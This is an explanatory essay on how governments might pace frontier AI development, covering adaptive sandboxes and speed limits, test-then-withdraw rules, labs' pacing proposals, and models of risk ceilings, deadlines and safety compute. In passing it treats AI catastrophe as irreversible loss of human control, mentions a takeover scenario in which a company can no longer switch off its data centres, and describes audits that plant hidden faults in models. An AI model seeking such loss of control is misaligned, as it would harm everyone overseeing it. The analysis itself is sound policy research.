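METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data for its next review, but this did not remove the uncertainty. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration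 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside government would therefore face a dispute about likelihoods without being able to see much of the evidence in dispute.

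Better evidence about the tests could be more useful than another reassuring result. Researchers can deliberately train models with hidden faults and count how many pass an audit. In the running example, two independent passes justify resuming only if dangerous systems pass less than 57 percent of the time, so they would not be enough if the audit missed two thirds of the planted faults. Even if the audit did better, planted faults may not be as hard to find as faults that arise by accident.

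## Writing rules that hold up whatever developers learn

The decision rules so far assumed a planner who decides how far AI goes. In practice, a government writes rules for companies that know more about their systems than it does and may lose less if something goes wrong. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the rule that gives such a government the best guaranteed outcome.

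### A firm that knows more and cares less

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm chooses how far to develop it and cannot go back. Each step makes society better off if the technology is beneficial and worse off if it is harmful. The regulator and the firm start with the same probability of harm and learn more as the technology advances. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what else the firm might discover, or when. (Acemoglu and Lensman, and Gans, assumed that everyone learns the same things.)

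The firm also cares less about harm than society does. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function. This is the case, for example, when a firm keeps all the gains but bears only part of the losses.

A rule sets a tax φ for each level at which the firm might stop. The tax can depend on what the regulator has learned, and an infinite tax is a ban. The regulator chooses the rule that solves

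max over φ of [ min over F of E[v] ],

where F is the way the firm learns. This is maxmin expected utility, except that the regulator is unsure what the firm will find out, rather than how likely harm is.

Suppose the running example now has three levels of development, with payoffs measured relative to a pause. Full development still gains 10 if AI is safe and loses 100 if it isn't. The firm receives the whole gain but counts only a fifth of the loss.

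| | Limited release | Wide release | Full development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's gain if beneficial | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Society's loss if harmful | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Society should take this step if the risk is below | 44% | 13% | 3.8% |
| The firm will take this step if the risk is below | 80% | 43% | 17% |

Suppose both start from the 20 percent forecast. Limited release is then worth 2.2 to society, wide release 0.6 and full development −12.

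### No tax up to a limit that moves

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guarantee from a rule they call an adaptive sandbox, which charges nothing up to a limit and bans everything beyond it. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, so the limit changes as that information changes.

No rule can guarantee more than direct control would achieve, because the firm might learn nothing that the regulator doesn't know. The sandbox guarantees at least that much, because the firm's private knowledge can't make the outcome worse. If the firm goes to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stops earlier, it must have had bad news, and news bad enough to stop a firm that cares less about harm than the regulator does would have stopped the regulator too.

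In the example, capping the firm at limited release guarantees society at least 2.2. If the firm learns before release whether the technology is harmful, it releases the technology only if it is beneficial, and society gets 3.2.

Taxes and subsidies below the limit interfere with this. A subsidy of more than 1 for reaching limited release would lead the firm to release a technology it knew to be harmful. A tax could stop the firm after mildly bad news, when society would still want it to go on. Some subsidies do preserve the guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the sandbox never does worse than those rules and sometimes does better. (The comparison leaves out rules that switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding progress.)

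The limit has to be adjustable because the regulator learns too. Suppose the regulator can run the safety test described earlier once, after limited release. A pass lowers its estimate from 20 to 12.2 percent, just under the 13 percent cutoff, so it raises the limit to allow wide release. A ceiling fixed at limited release would give up this gain. A quota requiring a set level of release would be worse than a ceiling, because the firm couldn't stop if it discovered harm.

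Governments already use similar rules. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies could test new financial products for six months before seeking approval for a wider release. By 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had their own versions, many with caps on customers or deposits. American drug trials expand in phases, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the legal scholar Allen's complaint that financial regulators became cheerleaders for the companies they had selected. In their model, such promotion amounts to a subsidy below the limit, which makes firms less responsive to bad news.

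Drug trials are the closest comparison. A regulator can learn about a drug from randomised trials, but Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that anyone knows how much the next generation of AI models will teach us about later, more powerful ones.

### When reassurance makes things worse

An AI catastrophe would probably happen all at once, so a firm developing AI may get either decisive bad news or no news. Each step without a disaster then makes the firm a little more confident. In the worst case, its confidence grows just fast enough for it to take the next step, but too slowly for society to want that step taken. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism".

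Without regulation, a firm that learns nothing will go to wide release and stop, because 20 percent is above its 17 percent cutoff for full development. Society gets 0.6. Now suppose that one in five harmful technologies reveals itself at wide release. If no harm appears, the firm's estimate falls from 20 to 16.7 percent, which is just low enough for it to continue. Every beneficial technology reaches full development, but so do four fifths of the harmful ones. Society gets

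0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−25)] = −9.

The firm has learned something true and drawn the right conclusion, yet society is 9.6 points worse off than if the firm had learned nothing. If wide release revealed every harmful technology, society would get 3.

A tax of 1.7 per step is right only for a firm that has learned nothing and still believes there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. It makes that firm stop at limited release. Suppose instead that about 9 percent of harmful technologies show their harm at limited release and another 60 percent at wide release. A firm that sees no harm will then pay the tax and continue each time, so 31 percent of harmful technologies reach full development.

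| Rule | Society's payoff if the firm learns nothing | Payoff if the firm gets just enough reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.6 | −9 |
| Tax of 1.7 per step | 2.2 | −1.3 |
| Limit at limited release | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Higher taxes on later steps would help, and a limit acts like an infinite tax on every step beyond it. If the regulator also doesn't know how much the firm cares about harm, any finite tax will be too small to stop some possible firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that in this case, without a limit, the worst-case loss can grow without bound if the possible harm grows without bound relative to the possible benefit.

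Even a modest difference in attitudes can have this effect. In one of their examples, society has a relative risk aversion of 2, and consumption at level l is exp(l) if the technology is beneficial and exp(−l) if it is harmful. As the technology advances, the worst-case loss levels off if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6 but grows without limit if it is 1.4. (They state this result for linear taxes too. But the firm's gains are bounded in this example, so any constant tax per unit would eventually stop it. The figures really describe an untaxed firm.)

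Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in 2025 that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo answer that learning doesn't protect society if the company decides when it has learned enough.

A limit also means that if the technology is beneficial and only the firm knows it, society gets 4 instead of 10 until the regulator finds out. Asking the firm can't improve the guarantee, because a weakly optimistic firm would also say it was confident. The regulator therefore has a strong reason to gather its own evidence.

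### A limit for each date

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add the passage of time. The technology now brings benefits or harm in every period, and the firm and the regulator can learn either by scaling it up or by waiting. The two kinds of evidence can interact, for instance when a side effect of widespread use takes years to appear.

The regulator caps the level of the technology at each date. It derives the caps from the path it would itself choose, using its own information and knowing that it can never reduce the level. The firm may not exceed the current cap and pays nothing if it stays at or below it.

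Waiting can be worthwhile even when the next step looks good. Suppose the payoffs in the example recur in each of two years, and the second year counts 90 percent as much as the first. The regulator puts the risk at 12 percent and will see one test result after a year. Moving from limited to wide release now adds 0.46 points over the two years, while waiting for the result and moving only after a pass adds 1.06. The cap should therefore stay at limited release for the first year, even though the 12 percent risk is below the 13 percent cutoff.

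Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem shows that these caps give the best guarantee over every way the firm might learn, even if the regulator doesn't know the firm's attitude to harm. The hard part of the proof concerns a firm that stays below the cap without having had bad news, perhaps just to keep the option of stopping later. They show that if this option is worth the delay to the firm, it is also worth it to society, which has more to lose from going too far.

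Their second theorem is about whether a regulator will stick to its rule. They call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not replace the rest of the rule with something that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee.

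Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same caps and let the firm reach them without a net charge, so it can differ only by rewarding the firm for progress. But once the firm is partway to the caps, the regulator does better by cancelling the rest of the reward, because any firm that stops as a result has had bad news and society would want it to stop.

The speed limit creates no such temptation. When a firm reaches the cap and asks for more, the regulator can't tell whether the firm's confidence is justified, so loosening the cap could do harm. The regulator also starts with a single probability of harm, so it avoids the inconsistency that led a maxmin planner to refuse a free safety test.

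Despite its name, the rule limits the level at each date, not the size of each jump. A firm that held back for two years could go straight to the third year's cap. The jump does no damage in the model, where harm depends only on the level. If sudden jumps in AI capability are dangerous in themselves, a regulator would need to limit them too.

Given time, researchers may also make a harmful technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a harmful technology become beneficial at a rate that falls as the technology advances. The adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, with caps that account for the chance of a fix.

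### Test first, then approve or withdraw

The two-stage rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) achieves the best possible outcome, judged by the regulator's beliefs. This is more than a guarantee, but it requires stronger assumptions about learning. In the first stage, the regulator either lets a developer release a model to everyone or requires a test on a limited number of users. In the second, the regulator uses the test results to approve the model or withdraw it.

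They can show this because everyone sees the test results, and the regulator knows how likely a test of any given size is to be informative. Suppose a test on 1 percent of the population is certain to be informative, and a smaller test's chance of being informative is the square root of its size as a fraction of that 1 percent. Suppose also that the information's expected future benefit, per member of the population, is a hundredth of the net cost of exposing one more person today. The best test then covers 0.25 percent of the population and has a 50 percent chance of being informative. A regulator who didn't know how the chance of learning depends on the size of the test couldn't do this calculation.

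Taxes fail in this model because developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Making developers pay for actual harm works if everyone agrees about the risks, but optimists expect to pay too little. A tax based on expected harm would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who could avoid it by pretending to be pessimists. A limit on users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

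Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company choosing to test in this way. But their testing stage is useful only if the regulator can withdraw a model afterwards. If release is irreversible, the rule reduces to allowing models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and banning the rest. The rule is therefore better suited to risks such as fraud or misinformation than to extinction risk or models whose weights anyone can download and keep.

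### What the guarantee assumes

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm and the regulator start with the same probability of harm, but their result also holds if the firm is more optimistic. A firm that believes the 5 percent forecast when the regulator believes the 20 percent one behaves exactly like a firm that shares the regulator's forecast but counts only 21 percent of any loss, and the model already covers such firms. A firm that is more pessimistic than the regulator might stop too soon, and then the guarantee could fail.

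A more serious problem is that the regulator needs a single prior of its own. In the example, the regulator should set the limit at limited release under the 20 percent forecast, set it at wide release under the 5 percent forecast, and allow full development under the 1 percent forecast. So the sandbox deals with ignorance about what firms will learn, but a government still needs one of the earlier rules to decide which forecast to use. Maxmin would put the limit at limited release.

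The regulator must also be able to see how far a firm has gone and stop it in time. Both are easier when the limit applies to customers than when it applies to a model inside the firm's own data centre. If even the lowest level of development could cause extinction, a limit above zero may come too late.

The model has only one firm. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest treating several competing firms as a single firm that is more willing to take risks. This accounts for the firms' haste but ignores how many of them there are. If the limit leaves each of five firms with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent, which is above the 9.1 percent breakeven in the running example.

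The regulator has no authority over foreign rivals. It can allow for them in setting the limit only by forecasting what they will do. Guerreiro and colleagues also model a single country, and call international cooperation essential when harm crosses borders.

### The companies' own proposals

In November 2026, two leading AI companies proposed limits on AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

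According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A wait limits how often AI can take part in its own improvement, but not how much stronger each model may be. A 90-day wait allows about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The bigger difference from Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is that a fixed wait ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned. If Amodei's embedded evaluators reported to a regulator with the power to extend the wait, the proposal would be much closer to an adaptive speed limit.

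OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. This resembles an adaptive sandbox because the limits depend on evidence. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

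Whether Downes is right depends on whose evidence can change the limit. A limit that depends on a regulator's own information might not move for years. If the limit rises whenever a company becomes more confident, it offers no protection against optimism based on weak evidence. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither of OpenAI's two essays on the subject mentions an outside verifier. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

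The companies also disagree about what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that the scores would not be comparable, because each company would measure perplexity on its own private code. Kaplan also showed that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same log perplexity, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A cap on perplexity alone would treat the two models as equally advanced and push companies towards that later training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

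Koh and Sanguanmoo's first paper extends the limit to technologies that can advance in several ways at once. The limit then applies to combinations, so a developer that does more of one kind of training is allowed less of another. They show that this gives the best guarantee when the regulator doesn't learn. To use it for AI, a regulator would need to know how initial and later training combine to create danger.

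Companies sometimes pause development without being forced to. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator should take such a decision very seriously, because a firm that cares less than society about harm will stop only when society would also want it to. But a real company may have other reasons to hold back. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced its own measures.

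## Guaranteeing a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator doesn't know what a firm will learn about its technology. A government that slows AI to make time for safety research also doesn't know how much the extra time will improve safety. Gan studies a regulator who has to write the rules before finding out, and who wants to promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling caps the danger of catastrophe in any month. The deadline limits how late AI may reach any level of capability, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. If safety research turns out to be weak, a strict ceiling could take years of delay to meet, and the regulator would then have to break the deadline.

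### Two sources of danger and one unknown

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab normally puts 50 percent of it into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research.

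The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, given that it hasn't struck yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model, and catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control. The term h(F) is the danger from operating that model, and k(F) is the danger from advancing to a stronger one, much like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state risk and transition risk. Slower development adds only to the danger from operating models, unless safety research uses the extra time.

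S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard of every later model. Each month the stock grows by

a × 0.086 × y,

where a is the productivity of safety research and y depends on the share of compute that safety research receives. At the usual 5 percent share, y is 1. If safety research received all the compute, y would be only 2.74, because Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns. The "fitted" productivity is a = 1, at which the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard every month.

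Nobody knows the research productivity a, so Gan requires a guarantee to hold at every value the regulator can't rule out. Under a fixed plan, higher productivity can only lower the hazard, so the guarantee only needs to be checked at the lowest credible value. This applies the logic of maxmin expected utility to an unknown quantity instead of a set of forecasts.

### The least productivity that could work

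The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or a monthly chance of about 4.8 percent. Split among three companies, that is about 1.6 percent each. The deadline is 12 months at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake at any of them. Four steps show what guaranteeing both the ceiling and the deadline requires.

1. **Protection needed.** Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At that rate, catastrophe would have a 94 percent chance of happening within a month.) This is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
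2. **Fastest possible learning.** With all compute in safety research and a = 1, one halving takes 2.9 months. The 5.8 halvings take about 17.2 months.
3. **Time available.** Full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
4. **Comparison.** At productivity a, the learning takes 17.2/a months. That fits into 30 months only if a is at least 0.57.

Below 0.57, no plan can guarantee both the risk ceiling and the deadline. Exceeding 0.57 doesn't make success certain, because the calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety research for the full 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model.

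### Learn first, then replay

Gan's plan for guaranteeing both the risk ceiling and the deadline starts with a year in which all compute goes to safety research and capabilities do not advance. The lab then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but exactly 12 months behind.

Growth in compute makes more of it available for safety research during the replay. Compute quadruples in a year, so an eighth of it is equivalent to half of the total a year earlier. Capability research gets that eighth, safety research gets the rest, and customers get none until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

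This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, the first year adds 1.96 to the stock of knowledge and the replay adds 2.78, for a total of 4.74. That is one halving more than the earlier calculation required, because advancing at full pace doubles the hazard of the final step. The extra halving accounts for most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.69. For productivity levels within that gap, Gan has neither found a working plan nor shown that none exists.

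At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent assumes the fitted productivity, which makes full speed look slightly better than it should in this comparison. At half the fitted productivity, the risk at full speed would be 94 percent. In the running example, an 8 percent risk would make continuing worth 101.2, barely more than a perfectly safe pause.

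Customers lose 13 percent of the value of services over five years, and all of the value over the first two. These figures do not account for the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. Most of the five-year value comes after the second year, when a full-speed lab has only a 25 percent chance of having avoided catastrophe. Multiplying the value of services by the chance of surviving to enjoy them gives at most about 30 percent of the five-year value for full speed and about 80 percent for the replay.

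If better evidence let the regulator rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough to meet the guarantee. Customers would keep 39 percent of compute during the replay, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent. However, the risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the more cautious plan.

The plan has three weak points:

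- **The first model must already be safe enough.** The lab operates it for a year while knowledge builds up from zero. In the scenario its hazard is about 0.002 a month, far below the ceiling.
- **Early knowledge must still protect later models.** If half of it became useless by the end of the takeoff period, the plan would need a productivity of 1.07, above the fitted value.
- **Compute must keep growing.** Gan assumes that it does so whatever the rules are. Over 30 months it would grow 32-fold while the lab earned nothing from customers, so someone else would have to pay for it.

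Safety research may produce more useful knowledge if it is done later. Suppose that it becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, but half of early knowledge is lost. The best time to begin a one-year pause is then month 9, which cuts the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. But if the lab resumes with its usual 5 percent safety share, no starting date keeps the hazard below the ceiling. The lab may also breach the ceiling before a delayed pause begins, and later research can't undo that.

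### Judgements, not estimates

The main inputs come from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 after less than a week of work. They supposed that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent risk, and that regulation based on outside risk assessments could cut the risk to about 40 percent. They also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They said they were highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

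To convert the fall from 75 to 40 percent into a productivity, Gan assumed that it came from a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stayed constant. The threshold of 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a productivity that Gan inferred from someone else's example.

The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are the same for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the same four steps would require a productivity of only about 0.35. A slower takeoff of 36 months lowers the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59 but raises the five-year cost of the cautious plan to 43 percent, because customers would wait four years for any service.

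### Fixing the danger or fixing the compute

A ceiling fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary with the productivity of safety research. Rules such as compute floors set shares of compute without reference to safety knowledge, so capability arrives on the same dates however productive the research is, and the risk varies instead.

Gan compares the AI Futures Project's options, and a pause that moves research compute into safety, by adjusting each to cause exactly a year of delay. The table shows how many percentage points each takes off the 75 percent risk at full speed. A minus sign means an increase in risk.

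| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| Pause, research compute goes to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Pause, all compute goes to customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |
| Ceiling on the hazard | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 |

The ceiling does badly because the lab in this comparison runs at full speed until the hazard reaches the limit in month 13. By then its models are dangerous to operate, and a lower hazard over many more months can add up to a higher total. If the regulator keeps the ceiling at 0.0492 instead of adjusting it, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it.

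But a lab can meet a ceiling in other ways. At the fitted productivity, slowing down at the last moment leaves a risk of 64.5 percent, while learning first and replaying leaves 2 percent. Both keep the same ceiling and the same deadline. The two promises therefore say very little about total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 for 30 months adds up to a probability of

1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) = 77 percent,

which is higher than the risk at full speed. A regulator who cares about the total should limit it directly, with a budget for the hazard over the whole period. Gan mentions this option and notes that it would face the same arithmetic about time.

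Fixed shares can also raise the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer operating every model. In the same case, an early one-year pause would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because compute would accumulate during the pause and the lab would then pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly. That result assumes that the danger from advancing is no greater when the lab advances faster. People who worry about a sudden jump after a pause doubt this assumption.

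A government that cannot accept any delay could take compute for safety research only from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this can cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying capability. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period.

### If productivity is too low, or nobody can measure the hazard

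Suppose the regulator can't rule out that productivity is half the fitted value. To have any chance of guaranteeing both the ceiling and the deadline, it must extend the deadline from 12 months to at least 16, or raise the ceiling from 0.049 to at least 0.082 a month. Better safety methods or a less dangerous final model would also help. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is useless, even because only one credible expert believes it, it can't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's own hazard.

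A regulator might also promise too much. If it adopted the cautious plan and productivity turned out to be 0.5, every level of capability would still arrive on time, but the hazard at the end would be about 0.18 a month, nearly four times the ceiling. The regulator could not detect this from the schedule.

Someone would have to measure the hazard to know whether a company is under the ceiling. The AI Futures Project suggests giving several independent assessors the same access to a company as its employees, and taking a weighted average of their risk estimates. Experts disagree so widely about AI catastrophe that the choice of weights could easily decide whether a company's estimated risk is below 1 percent a month. The forecasters expect companies to put pressure on assessors, and they warn that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. It is also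 unclear what the assessors would be predicting, since a takeover could begin when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, long before anyone dies.

This is a good argument for enforcing compute shares instead. Learning first and replaying is a schedule of compute shares, so auditors could check it without measuring the hazard every month. The regulator would need estimates of hazard and productivity only to design the schedule. However, auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and much real work is both. To address this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish their safety work, so that any company that used its safety compute to improve its models would also help its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5 percent of compute and rise to 25 percent once the system worked. Gan's plan requires 100 percent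 for a year and assumes that none of the work makes models more capable.

### When rivals respond

Gan's guarantee covers one lab that follows the rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition among three labs, each of which chooses how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

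Each lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce the total hazard of development by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.0025. The rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds by moving faster. The other term reflects the incentive to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ at 0.075. The prize is a fraction π of the industry's value, and Gan sets π at one half. With three labs, the hurdle is about 0.083. A planner who set one research share for all of them would face a hurdle of only 0.0025, and so would accept far more delay.

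| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One lab adopts 0.06% alone | Rivals use 35% | – | 57% |

One lab's restraint achieves about 27 percent of what the common rule would. A lab that kept both promises would therefore still be exposed to catastrophes that its competitors caused. Gan assumes the speed of the race, though, by choosing κ so that the labs put half their compute into research. No value of κ produces that split if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent.

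The 47 percent in the table is far above the 2 percent that learning first achieves with the same delay and productivity, because the racing model fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute. Requiring more safety research helps, but competition offsets some of the gain. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of compute to safety, the three labs would raise capability research to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. For this reason, Gan expects little change in speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop.

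A common rule for American labs would not bind foreign labs. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the 12-month deadline represents a foreign rival whose behaviour never changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the rival as a country that starts six months behind and copies part of the leader's progress. Copying yields less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A leader that pauses for the full 12 months therefore has no lead when it resumes.

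When such a rival is racing, the ceiling that slows the leader at the last moment raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it lets the follower catch up when both countries' models are most dangerous. Compute floors of 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety lower the risk to 41 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the other country goes on to complete its own, the risk is 86 percent even with the floors.

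The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, partly because slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy. It adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. A government that plans to do this is promising to meet the deadline, but to keep the risk ceiling only while its rival stays behind.
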